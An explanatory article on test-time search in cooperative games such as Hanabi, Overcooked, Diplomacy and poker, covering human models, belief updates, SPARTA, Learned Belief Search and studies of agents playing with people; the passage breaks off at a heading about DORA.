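# Search at test time on top of a trained policy when human behaviour is unfamiliar

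## Policies, human models and unfamiliar play

In test-time search, a game-playing program simulates the results of several possible actions during play before choosing one. The program starts from a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what the player has seen so far. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network trained before the game begins, and the program searches for a better action in the current position than the one the network would choose.

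Search helped programs reach superhuman play in chess, Go and poker, where the other player is an opponent. Working with people poses a different problem, because training can include only a model of human players, and real people play in ways that the model does not. Regularisation penalises the search for moving away from a chosen policy, usually one learned from human games, so that a human partner can still follow what the program is doing.

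### A card game with two words

This section uses a toy game to introduce its terms. Two players, a guesser and a hinter, form a team. The guesser holds two cards, one on the left and one on the right, and cannot see their faces. One card wins a point for the team and the other wins nothing. The hinter sees both cards and may say one word, "red" or "blue", and then the guesser plays one card. The words have nothing to do with the colour of the cards.

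The hinter's policy is two probabilities, the chance of saying "red" when the left card wins and the chance of saying it when the right card wins. The guesser's policy is the chance of playing the left card after each word. To win every round, the two need a convention, a shared but arbitrary understanding of what an action means. "Red means left" and "red means right" work equally well.

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. In this game it settles on one of the two conventions by luck, and the resulting pair wins every round. When a hinter from one training run plays with a guesser from another, half of such pairs win every round and the other half lose every round. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the same problem with robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run fixes left or right at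 random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. The odds get worse with more options. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who score only if they pull the same one of ten identical levers, which they manage one time in ten.

Chess programs don't have these problems. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play in principle converges to a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee does not extend to games with cooperation, however much computing power is used. They give the example of agents that learn language only by talking to each other, which would almost certainly not end up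 speaking English.

The obvious remedy is to learn from people. Behavioural cloning does this by training a policy, through supervised learning, to predict the moves in recorded human games. Suppose a club has recorded its two-word games, and four in five members use "red means left" while the fifth uses the reverse. A clone that sees only the current round will say "red" 80% of the time when the left card wins and 20% of the time when the right card wins. The clone serves as a human model if it stands in for people while another agent trains. The best response to it, the policy that scores highest with that fixed partner, plays left after "red" and right after "blue", and wins 80% of rounds.

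No member of the club plays like the clone. Four in five win every round with the new agent, and the rest lose every round. A human guesser would suspect a different convention after two or three losses in a row. Training did not reward the best response for adjusting to losses, because its training partner chose a convention afresh each round, so a loss carried no information about what "red" would mean next time.

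### Hanabi and Diplomacy

Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. The two-player version has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Both players hold five cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand, which uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card or finishing a stack restores a token. A played card succeeds if it comes next on its stack; otherwise the team loses one of its three lives. After playing or discarding, the player draws a replacement.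 The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has taken one more turn after the deck runs out.

Each card on the stacks counts one point, up to 25, but a team that loses all three lives scores zero. Although Bard and colleagues follow this published rule, much other research lets the team keep its points, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. The rule matters most when playing with strangers, because three misread hints can reduce a score of 20 to zero.

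A team cannot score 25 if its players take hints only literally. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all the cards they need to play. So players infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a partner points out a single red card early on, the hint literally means only that the card is red. An experienced player takes it to mean "play it", because the partner would otherwise have little reason to mention the card.

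Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding the armies and fleets of a European power. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres, and whoever controls 18 centres wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit may hold, move, support another unit or carry an army across water. Units are equally strong, so an attack gains strength from the support of other units. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which French and German armies both move to Burgundy and block each other. French support from Marseille would get the French army in, but an Italian attack on Marseille would cancel that support. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) scores a draw by dividing the square of each player's centre count by the sum of everyone's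 squares, so survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres get about 66%, 23% and 11%. The "no-press" version of the game forbids messages, but *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that players still signal through their orders. An unrequested support can propose an alliance, and where the rules let players submit impossible orders, even one of those can suggest whom to attack.

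### Three ways to be unfamiliar

A real partner can take the game into positions that were rare in training, use a familiar action to mean something different, or be much stronger or weaker than the human model. These problems often occur together, but they affect different learned parts of an agent.

An agent's policy can fail in positions that are out-of-distribution, meaning rare or absent in its training data. A person can create such a position by doing something harmless that no training partner did. In the two-word game, this happens if the hinter says "green". The guesser's network still returns a probability of playing left, but no training example ever pushed that number towards a sensible value. The network's actions in such states can be arbitrarily bad, according to *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *OvercookedV2*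 (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports examples from Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. When a human left plates on several counters, agents able to carry out every step of making soup stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

A changed meaning does its damage in the agent's belief about hidden information. The guesser wants the probability that the left card wins, given the word "red". If either card is equally likely to win beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

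P(left wins | "red") = P("red" | left wins) / [P("red" | left wins) + P("red" | right wins)].

Both terms on the right come from a model of the hinter. With the club's clone, the answer is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. With a member who uses the reverse convention, the true figure is zero, but the position doesn't look odd to the guesser, who has heard that word thousands of times. If the hinter uses a word that the model rules out, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and the guesser has no belief. This has happened in Hanabi with SmartBot, a hand-written program that assumes its partner follows SmartBot's own rules. SmartBot could rule out every identity for one of its cards, and it crashed when Bard and colleagues paired it with a learned agent.

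Learned agents' failures are harder to notice. In 2020 Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents by one self-play method, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

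Differences in skill mostly cause errors in predicting the partner's next move. An agent may give a hint expecting its partner to play the card at once, but a beginner misses the point and the hint is wasted. With an expert, the agent may underestimate its partner and give two hints where one would have been enough. A single clone trained on players of mixed skill predicts neither beginners nor experts well. As Hu and colleagues observed in 2022, a clone of mostly average players tends to play at an average level itself, so an agent that trains with it gets little practice with better players.

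Gessler and colleagues tested the boundary between unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar meanings. In their simplest case, a guessing game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons to light a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one pet and even for the other, so Bob can name the pet from the bulb without any convention between them. Agents from separate self-play runs still failed with each other, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used to light. A Bob who had trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with every partner.

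They then tried a similar fix in Overcooked. During training, they repeatedly paired separately trained agents, stored every tenth state of the resulting games, and started later self-play games from those states. No agent learned alongside a different one, so the agents had no chance to agree on conventions. In the Counter Circuit layout, ordinary self-play agents scored 163 with copies of themselves and 59 with others. Agents trained with the extra starting states scored 184 and 140. Most of the apparent failure to coordinate had been a failure to handle unfamiliar states, though a gap of 44 points remained.

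The result changed once the game required communication. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. Self-play agents invented codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. In the simplest of these layouts, they scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with others (wrong dishes cost points). The extra starting states raised the second score only to −17, a small change given that scores varied by more than 100 points between pairings. The extra states helped more in a kitchen where one cook shows the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot, raising the score from 36 to 112. This is perhaps because the ingredient itself is evidence of the recipe, so a partner can learn to read it without a private code. The distinction matters for search because a simulation can reveal that a move throws away a life only if it starts from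 a sound guess at the hidden cards.

### How small departures add up

Even an ordinary partner can lead the game into unfamiliar positions. Suppose each human move has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that the game has left familiar positions after n human moves is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% after ten moves and 64% after twenty. Even at 1% per move, it is about 18% after twenty moves.

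Twenty moves is less than one full game of Hanabi. Forty cards remain after the deal. Players draw one after each play or discard, and both take a last turn once the deck is empty, so a game that runs through the deck has at least 21 turns per player, not counting hints.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the chance is 5% at every move whatever happened earlier. This is not strictly true, because people have habits. If one partner in ten makes an unfamiliar move half the time and the other nine never do, the average is still 5% per move, but only about 10% of games leave familiar territory within twenty moves, all of them with that same tenth of partners. An average score over many people can therefore hide a group for whom the agent hardly works. The formula also counts only the first departure, though some games drift back to ordinary positions while in others one odd position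 leads to the next.

### Why a best response is best only for its model

Let J(a, b) be the average score of agent a with partner b. Training a best response means finding the a that maximises J(a, model). The real person is not part of that expression, so a best response can, as Anthony and colleagues write, be "arbitrarily poor against policies other than those it responds to".

Models trained to imitate people still mispredict many of their moves. The Hanabi clone that Hu and colleagues trained in 2022 on about 235,000 online games predicted 63.6% of the moves in games outside its training data. In Diplomacy, Paquette and colleagues' network predicted 61.3% of individual orders when given the true preceding orders, and 23.5% of complete sets of orders. These figures somewhat overstate the error, since a position often has several reasonable moves and people choose differently among them.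 Clones can also differ from people in strength. Bakhtin and colleagues report that clones play worse than the people they imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy. The Hanabi clone scored higher than people did, with 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself compared with an average of 15.88 in the human games, partly because it always chose its most probable move and so avoided many occasional mistakes.

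The best response to this clone scored 23.19 with it, much more than the clone scored with itself, but that result guarantees a far lower score with a real person. Suppose, generously, that the clone's and the person's move probabilities overlap by 95% in every position. Over twenty partner moves, this guarantees that at least 36% of games go exactly as they would have gone with the clone. In the remaining 64%, the score could fall anywhere from 0 to 25. The guaranteed average is therefore 23.19 minus 0.64 × 25, or about 7 points. Games with real partners will usually score higher than this worst case.

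Hu and colleagues suspected that 23.19 was itself a sign of a problem. A learning agent that plays long enough against one fixed network can find odd actions that make the network respond slightly better, for reasons unrelated to how people think. Neither the clone nor its data defines a proper reply to a convention that no human ever used. A person who meets such an action may be baffled, give up their normal habits or quit. If they play on, the game moves still further from anything in the agent's training.

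## Recomputing a move during play, 2017 to 2021

Poker programs needed test-time search early, because a human opponent may bet any amount and the programs' policies covered only a few.

### Unexpected bets in poker

Researchers did most of this work in heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve in advance. Programs solved a smaller version with only a few bet sizes and used the result as a blueprint policy, a policy fixed before play that search is then meant to improve.

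Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the blueprint covers bets of 50 and 100, and a human bets 75. The standard remedy, action translation, was to treat the bet as one of the known sizes. If no more betting follows, calling a bet of 50 makes a final pot of 200, so a program that treats the 75 as 50 calls with any hand that wins at least 25% of the time. But calling 75 makes a final pot of 250, so the hand must win 30% of the time to break even. A hand that wins 27% of the time loses 7.5 chips per call on average, and an opponent who notices can keep betting 75.

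Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, had the program re-solve the rest of the hand with the actual bet included. After the bet of 75, the program builds a model of the possible continuations, computes a strategy for them and adds it to the blueprint. It repeats this if the opponent makes another bet that isn't in the blueprint.

The test compared action translation with re-solving by exploitability, which is how much more a policy loses to its best possible opponent than an equilibrium policy would. (In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone.) It used a simplified poker game with bets of half the pot, three-quarters of the pot and the full pot, and one player's blueprint lacked the three-quarters bet. With action translation, that player's exploitability was 1.465 big blinds per hand, the big blind being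 a forced bet that one player makes before each deal. The best version of re-solving reduced it by over 90%, to 0.119, and the worst reduced it to 0.150.

Brown and Sandholm used the method in Libratus, which played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days in January 2017. Libratus re-solved the hand when play reached the third of the four betting rounds, and again after every later bet by its opponent. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the first time a program had beaten top players at no-limit poker. The match tested the whole program, so the margin doesn't show how much re-solving contributed.

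### Guarding against an opponent's other plans

Re-solving is harder in poker than in chess because the program cannot see its opponent's cards. Brown and Sandholm explain the difficulty with a coin game. Player 1 sees how a coin has landed and may sell it, earning 50 cents on average if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails. If player 1 doesn't sell, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

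Suppose that under the blueprint, player 1 keeps the coin three-quarters of the time when it is heads and half the time when it is tails. A kept coin then has a 60% chance of being heads, so a search that assumes this probability will have player 2 always guess heads. Player 1 can respond by selling every head for 50 cents and keeping every tail for a dollar, an average profit of 75 cents. If player 2 guesses heads only a quarter of the time, player 1 can at best break even on average.

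A safe version of re-solving lets player 1 leave the simulated game before play continues, taking the amount that the best reply to the blueprint would have earned from there. Player 2's new strategy must therefore hold player 1 to no more than that amount, whichever way the coin landed. In this example, player 1 earns fifty cents against player 2's blueprint by keeping a coin that landed tails. If player 2 always guessed heads, player 1 would earn a dollar instead, so this version rules out that strategy.

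The danger occurs in larger games, but not consistently. In most of Brown and Sandholm's poker tests, the version that relied on the blueprint performed well. In one test, however, that version raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while the version with the option to leave lowered exploitability to 23.

Safe re-solving also works when the opponent makes a bet that isn't in the blueprint. It weights the opponent's possible hands by the deal and the program's own earlier moves, without predicting how the opponent would bet with each hand. A search that uses the blueprint to make that prediction has no probability for a bet outside it, so Brown and Sandholm had to start that kind of search one step earlier, before the bet.

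The guarantee requires a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so a limit on the opponent's winnings also limits the program's losses. In a team game, the worst possible partner would waste every life, and a policy prepared for that partner would be useless with anyone else. Ignoring the partner's policy would also lose the conventions through which the team shares information. Even in poker, the guarantee is weaker for unexpected bets, because the program must estimate what the opponent could have earned elsewhere. Exploitability can increase by up to twice the largest error in those estimates.

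### SPARTA: search with a partner who follows the blueprint

Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, brought search to Hanabi with a method called SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents). In its simpler form, one player searches while every other player follows a blueprint that the whole team knows. The blueprint is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same move in the same situation. On each turn the searching player does the following:

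1. It updates its belief, a list of every hand it might hold with a probability for each. The list starts from card counts, and a hint removes the hands that contradict it. After a partner's move, the program works out what the blueprint would have done in the partner's seat for each hand on the list, and removes the hands for which the answer differs from the actual move.
2. It draws a hand from the belief and tries each legal action with that hand.
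3. It plays out the rest of the game with everyone, itself included, following the blueprint. One such simulated continuation is a rollout.
4. After many rollouts it compares the average scores, and leaves the blueprint only if another action beats the blueprint's action by more than 0.05 points.

If B(h) is the probability of hand h and π(m | h) is the chance that the partner makes move m when the searcher holds h, the update is

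B′(h) = B(h) π(m | h) / Σ B(h′) π(m | h′),

where the sum runs over all hands h′ on the list. The value of an action a is

Q(a) = Σ B′(h) × (average final score after a with hand h, everyone then following the blueprint).

Suppose the red stack stands at 1, and the agent has narrowed one of its cards to red 1 (useless), red 2 (playable now) or red 3 (needed later), all equally likely. Under the blueprint, the partner points out the card if it is red 2 and otherwise discards one of their own cards. The partner discards, which rules out red 2 and leaves red 1 and red 3 equally likely. In rollouts, discarding the agent's card averages 20.2 points if it is red 1 and 19.0 if it is red 3, or 19.6 overall. The blueprint would give a hint, which averages 19.4 in either case. The gain of 0.2 exceeds the threshold, so the agent discards the card.

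Search improved every blueprint that Lerer and colleagues tried. These are average scores out of 25 in two-player Hanabi:

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| Deep Q-network (learned) | 23.45 | 24.30 | 24.49 |
| Simplified Action Decoder (learned) | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

With the strongest blueprint, the share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 71.1% when one player searched and to 75.5% when both did. All the players in these teams were programs that shared a blueprint.

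Lerer and colleagues also prove that search cannot lower the expected score by more than 2TΔ|A|/√N, where T is the maximum number of turns, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of rollouts per turn. With 60 turns, a range of 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 rollouts, the bound is 600 points, far more than the full range of scores, so at realistic settings the evidence for SPARTA comes from its measured scores. The theorem does show that the error from random sampling shrinks towards zero as the number of rollouts increases. However, the proof assumes that the search starts from an exact belief, and more rollouts cannot correct an inaccurate belief.

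Because the search needs an exact belief, two players also cannot simply both run it. Once one of them leaves the blueprint, the other draws false conclusions from the move. In the version behind the table's last column, each player reruns the partner's search, with the same random seed, for every hand the partner might see. There can be nearly 10 million such hands, so the players postpone the calculation until hints have narrowed the list to an agreed limit. With SmartBot, a game took about 90 core-hours in this version and 2 when only one player searched. No human partner could follow this procedure, so only the single-player form could be used with people.

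### When no hand explains the partner's move

In the red card example, the partner could play a card from their own hand, which the blueprint does in none of the three cases. The update then becomes zero divided by zero, as it did with the unexpected word in the two-word game. The belief is empty, so the agent has no hand from which to start a rollout. A person might make this move for an ordinary reason, such as remembering an old hint or reading the agent's last hint under another convention.

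A less visible error occurs when at least one possible hand explains the move. Suppose the partner is a beginner who would have discarded the card whatever it was. The red 2 is then as likely as before, but the agent has removed it from the list. If discarding a red 2 leads to 18.7 points, the true average for the discard is (20.2 + 19.0 + 18.7) / 3 = 19.3, which is worse than the hint that the blueprint recommended. Every rollout was correct for the hand it started from, but none started from the red 2. This error is probably the more common one early in a game, when so many hands are possible that at least one usually fits whatever the partner does.

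Lerer and colleagues encountered empty beliefs when they let two copies of SmartBot search independently, each wrongly assuming that the other followed the blueprint. They fixed this by adding some uncertainty to the model of the partner. In a simple version, the agent assumes that its partner follows the blueprint 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of 20 moves at random. A move that the blueprint would not make under any hand then has the same probability, 0.25%, under every hand, so the belief stays as it was before the move. The agent can search again, but it has learned nothing from the move. The beginner's discard still misleads it, because the agent now gives the red 2 a probability of only about 0.1%.

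*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar precaution in an earlier Hanabi program. In forming its belief, the program gave 99% of the weight to the result of Bayesian updating and 1% to an estimate based only on card counts and hints.

When both players searched independently, with 5% uncertainty about the partner and no threshold for leaving the blueprint, they averaged 14.41, far below the 22.99 that SmartBot scored without search. A threshold of 0.1 points raised the average to 23.62, and one of 0.2 raised it to 24.18, about the same as when only one player searched. More uncertainty about the partner lowered the score in nearly every case. A partner's departures from the blueprint therefore seem to do little harm if they are rare and made only for a clear gain.

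Lerer and colleagues state that their method assumes perfect knowledge of the other players' policies. They consider this reasonable for robots that one company builds to work together, and leave imperfect models of the partner to future work. The assumption is unlikely to hold for human partners. The Hanabi clone in the previous section mispredicted more than a third of human moves, even though it had learned from human games.

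### Learned Belief Search

SPARTA's exact belief is fragile, and it also takes a lot of computation, because the program must run the blueprint for every possible hand after every move, and the number of hands grows quickly with the number of cards. In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) replaced the list of possible hands with a neural network that predicts the player's own hand from the history of the game. They trained it by supervised learning on games the blueprint played with itself, with the true hands as the answers.

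The belief network predicts the hand one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | history) = P(c₁ | history) × P(c₂ | history, c₁) × … × P(cₙ | history, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁).

Each prediction takes account of the cards the network has already placed in the hand. If only one red 5 remains unseen and the network has placed it in the first position, it can avoid placing another in the second. The search draws complete hands this way and discards any that contradict the visible cards or the hints. If too few valid hands remain, the agent plays the blueprint's move.

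A second change was to the policy network. Most Hanabi agents use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from turn to turn. In a rollout, the simulated partner sees a hand that the search has just drawn, so its memory should reflect having seen those cards throughout the game. With an ordinary recurrent network, the program would have to replay the game from the start for every hand it draws. Hu and colleagues fed the recurrent part only public information, such as hints, discards and played cards. A separate part without a memory receives both this information and the partner's hand, and the network multiplies the two outputs together. The public memory is the same for every drawn hand, so the program computes it once. Four years later, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) still used a Hanabi policy with public and private parts, along with a belief network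 that predicts card by card.

The search also stops each rollout after a fixed number of moves and adds the blueprint's estimate of the points still to come. With 16-move rollouts, it achieved 91% of the improvement from exact search and ran 4.6 times faster. With one-move rollouts, it achieved 55% and ran 35.8 times faster. The percentages are averages over three blueprints of different strength. The strongest blueprint scored 24.08 without search, 24.52 with SPARTA and 24.48 with 16-move rollouts, which cut the time per game from SPARTA's 215 seconds to 47.

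Search helped the weakest blueprint most. That blueprint averaged 15.38 after an hour of training, and SPARTA raised the score to 19.53 and Learned Belief Search to 19.27. Search can evidently correct many of a poor policy's blunders as long as the partner plays by that same policy. In a variant with seven cards per hand, SPARTA ran out of memory, while Learned Belief Search still raised the score from 23.67 to 24.26.

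Hu and colleagues warn that the learned belief is accurate only when the other players follow the blueprint, because the network is trained before anyone searches. When both players searched independently, the average score was 24.34, below the 24.48 with one searcher but above the blueprint's 24.08. This loss is much smaller than in SPARTA's worst case, though the experiments used different blueprints and thresholds. It may also have helped that the learned network never rules out a hand completely. The network could still be wrong with an unfamiliar partner, because it would treat a person's hint as if it came from another copy of the blueprint.

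The network can become inaccurate even with a familiar partner. Playing every rollout to the end of the game gave slightly lower scores than stopping after 16 moves. Hu and colleagues suspect that longer rollouts steered the agent towards positions that were rare in training, where both the belief and the value estimates were less reliable. They report in support that the belief network failed completely at some point in 0.1% of games with full rollouts and in 0.0083% with shortened ones. Search is useful partly because it finds good moves that the blueprint neglected, and those moves are the most likely to lead to positions that were rare in training. Hu and colleagues suggest retraining the belief network on games played with search.

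### Fine-tuning the policy during play

SPARTA chooses only the next move and assumes that everyone returns to the blueprint afterwards, so it misses plans that pay off only if two moves change together, such as an unusual hint followed by an unusual reply. A player in two-player Hanabi has about 20 actions on a turn, but a plan for the partner must specify a reply in each situation that could arise. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, put the number of joint plans for two moves at around 20²⁰.

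They avoided listing the plans by continuing to train the policy network during the game. The program copies the blueprint, simulates many continuations from hands in its current belief, and adjusts the copy's weights to maximise

(points over the next H moves under the new policy) + (points after that under the blueprint).

Because similar situations share the same weights, an improvement in one simulated continuation can carry over to others. In the single-player form, the program looked three moves ahead and made 5,000 training updates to a copy of the blueprint. It then compared the copy with the blueprint on 10,000 simulated games. If the copy was better by at least 0.05 points, the program used it for the next three moves and then searched again. Otherwise it made the blueprint's move.

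In ordinary Hanabi, the benefit of fine-tuning over SPARTA was too small to distinguish from chance. Single-player SPARTA raised the blueprint's average score from 24.23 to 24.57, and fine-tuning raised it to 24.59. Fickinger and colleagues then used a harder version with at most two hint tokens instead of eight. When both players used the fine-tuned policy, they got a perfect score in 31.0% of games, compared with 26.9% for SPARTA's two-player version and 17.5% for the blueprint. In these joint searches, the program searched once and gave the resulting policy to both players, which is impossible with a human partner.

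Fine-tuning during play needed much more computation than SPARTA. SPARTA took 4 seconds per move, while fine-tuning took 88 seconds for a single player looking three moves ahead and 180 for a joint search, on more hardware. The method was most impressive with a weak policy in Ms. Pac-Man, a single-player video game. Fine-tuning during play raised a poorly trained agent's score from 1,880 to 5,510, while ordinary training with the same number of additional samples raised it only to 1,920. Adapting to the current position was much more efficient than trying to improve everywhere. However, the Ms. Pac-Man simulator contains the real rules for everything the agent meets, whereas the single-player Hanabi search depends on a belief and a partner model that both come from the blueprint.

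Fickinger and colleagues also note that the method could get stuck if it starts from a weak policy, because training makes small changes to existing weights and may never find a completely different way to play.

### Fine-tuning the belief during play

Changing a policy during play makes the old belief model out of date, because it learned what hands to expect under the old policy. A belief network could in principle take any policy as an input, but *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* reports that nobody had yet made this work. Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022) instead proposed training the belief model further during the game. Once the player has settled on its new policy, the program specialises the belief model to that policy in the current situation, so the network doesn't need a description of the policy as input.

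Sokota and colleagues used large versions of Hanabi to demonstrate a method for keeping a program's beliefs up to date with a changing policy. The method allowed an approximate search over beliefs based on public information, even when there were too many possible hands to list. It requires the program to simulate the policy, and with a human partner the program can simulate only a model of the human. More training on simulated games will make the beliefs fit that model more closely, including where the model differs from the person.

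Another approach limits how far the policy moves, so that the old belief stays approximately right. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, let every player in a team search, with a penalty for leaving the blueprint. They prove that, with enough rollouts and small enough changes, the team's expected score does not fall. In Hanabi, their method matched or exceeded searches based on public beliefs in about a hundredth of the search time. The penalty keeps each player close to the policy that the team's programs assume. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* had already added a similar penalty to SPARTA, using a policy learned from human games as the reference.

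## Trained agents meet people, 2019 to 2026

In these experiments, the Hanabi agents that used search played with other programs. Most of the evidence about human partners comes from agents that play directly from their trained network, without searching.

### Overcooked in 2019

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked with five small kitchens. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps.

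The researchers expected agents that had trained only with other agents to struggle more in cooperative games than in competitive ones. In their small example of a competitive game, a program picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if its opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, it picks the branch where the two players can get 8 points together, but if its partner blunders they get 1, the worst result available.

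For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people, split the recordings in half and trained a clone on each half. They used one clone as the human model during training and kept the other as a human proxy, which takes the place of people in tests.

The experiment compared an agent trained by self-play, an agent trained in a population of three, and a best response to the first clone. The self-play and population agents did very well with their usual partners, but with the second clone, which served as the human proxy, they struggled to match a clone that only imitated people. The best response did much better with the proxy, though not as well as an agent trained with the proxy itself. The two clones differed enough to lower the best response's score, even though both came from the same small pool of human games.

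Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The best-response agent scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In some kitchens it also outscored pairs of people.

The gap was smaller than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed it by adapting to the agent. In one kitchen, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to step aside. A clone cannot learn this during a game. The researchers removed 41 recordings, many of people who mainly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

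It is also unclear why training with the clone helped. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it sees more of the kitchen's possible states. Carroll and colleagues doubted that this explained their result, but accepted that training on enough different states "could recoup most of the lost performance". Gessler and colleagues' later experiment with extra starting states supports that suggestion, at least in Counter Circuit, one of the original five kitchens. The 2019 study shows that training with a rough human model beats ordinary self-play, but it doesn't show that the training partner has to be modelled on humans.

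### A planner with the wrong human model

Carroll and colleagues also tested planning during play, with the proxy but not with people. The planning took so much computation that they could use only two kitchens.

One planner computed the best joint plan for both cooks, assuming the partner would play perfectly. It carried out its own first step, observed what the partner had done and planned again. It outscored the learned agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score fell sharply with the proxy, largely because its plans relied on efficient movement and human play is much slower.

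Another planner used a clone to predict its partner's moves. It did well when its partner was that same clone. When its partner was the other clone, the two cooks often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game, and they earned little or nothing. For example, suppose the cooks meet in a narrow passage. The planner predicts that its partner will step back, so it waits, but the partner waits too. Because nothing in the kitchen has changed, the planner makes the same prediction and waits again.

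The loops were partly due to the experiment's design. To keep planning computationally feasible, the researchers had both clones always choose their most probable action, whereas a person would eventually try something else. The planner also had no trained policy to fall back on, unlike searches that start from a blueprint. Still, replanning did not help, because although each new plan started from the true state of the kitchen, it used the same wrong model of the partner.

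### A Hanabi partner that people disliked

In Hanabi, researchers first tried to remove private codes from training. Carroll and colleagues mention an agent that hinted "red" or "yellow" to mean that its partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. Hu, Lerer and colleagues designed other-play in 2020 to prevent codes like this. Self-play looks for the policy π that maximises J(π, π), the average score with an exact copy. Other-play maximises

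the average of J(π, φ(π)) over random relabellings φ,

where a relabelling renames parts of the game without changing its rules. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so the partner in training is a copy with its colours shuffled. After shuffling, the copy might use "green" or "blue" for the newest card, and the code fails. A code in which a hint of any colour points to the newest card still works, so training favours it.

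Other-play removes only choices that a relabelling can swap. One team might use colour hints for "play this" and rank hints for "keep this", while another does the reverse. Colours and ranks follow different rules, so no relabelling turns one system into the other, and other-play could produce either. It doesn't help in the two-word game, where swapping "red" and "blue" turns each convention into the other, so every policy wins half the time under other-play.

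Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, cite earlier results in which a self-play agent averaged 24.0 points with copies of itself and 9.2 with people. An agent trained with other-play averaged 24.1 with copies of itself and 15.8 with people. Few people took part, and each played only one game with each agent. For comparison, pairs of people on one Hanabi website averaged 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

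A 2021 study by Siu and colleagues compared a learned agent, other-play, with SmartBot, the hand-written program that Lerer and colleagues had used as a blueprint. Twenty-nine people, most with experience of the game, played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

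The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference in scores. Scores also rose between the first and second sets of games, which Siu and colleagues attribute to people learning. A person who works hard to make sense of a strange partner can raise the team's score and still dislike the partner, so the score alone may not reveal a problem. Neither agent searched during play, so the study did not test the stronger version of SmartBot, which does search.

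### DORA among human-like players

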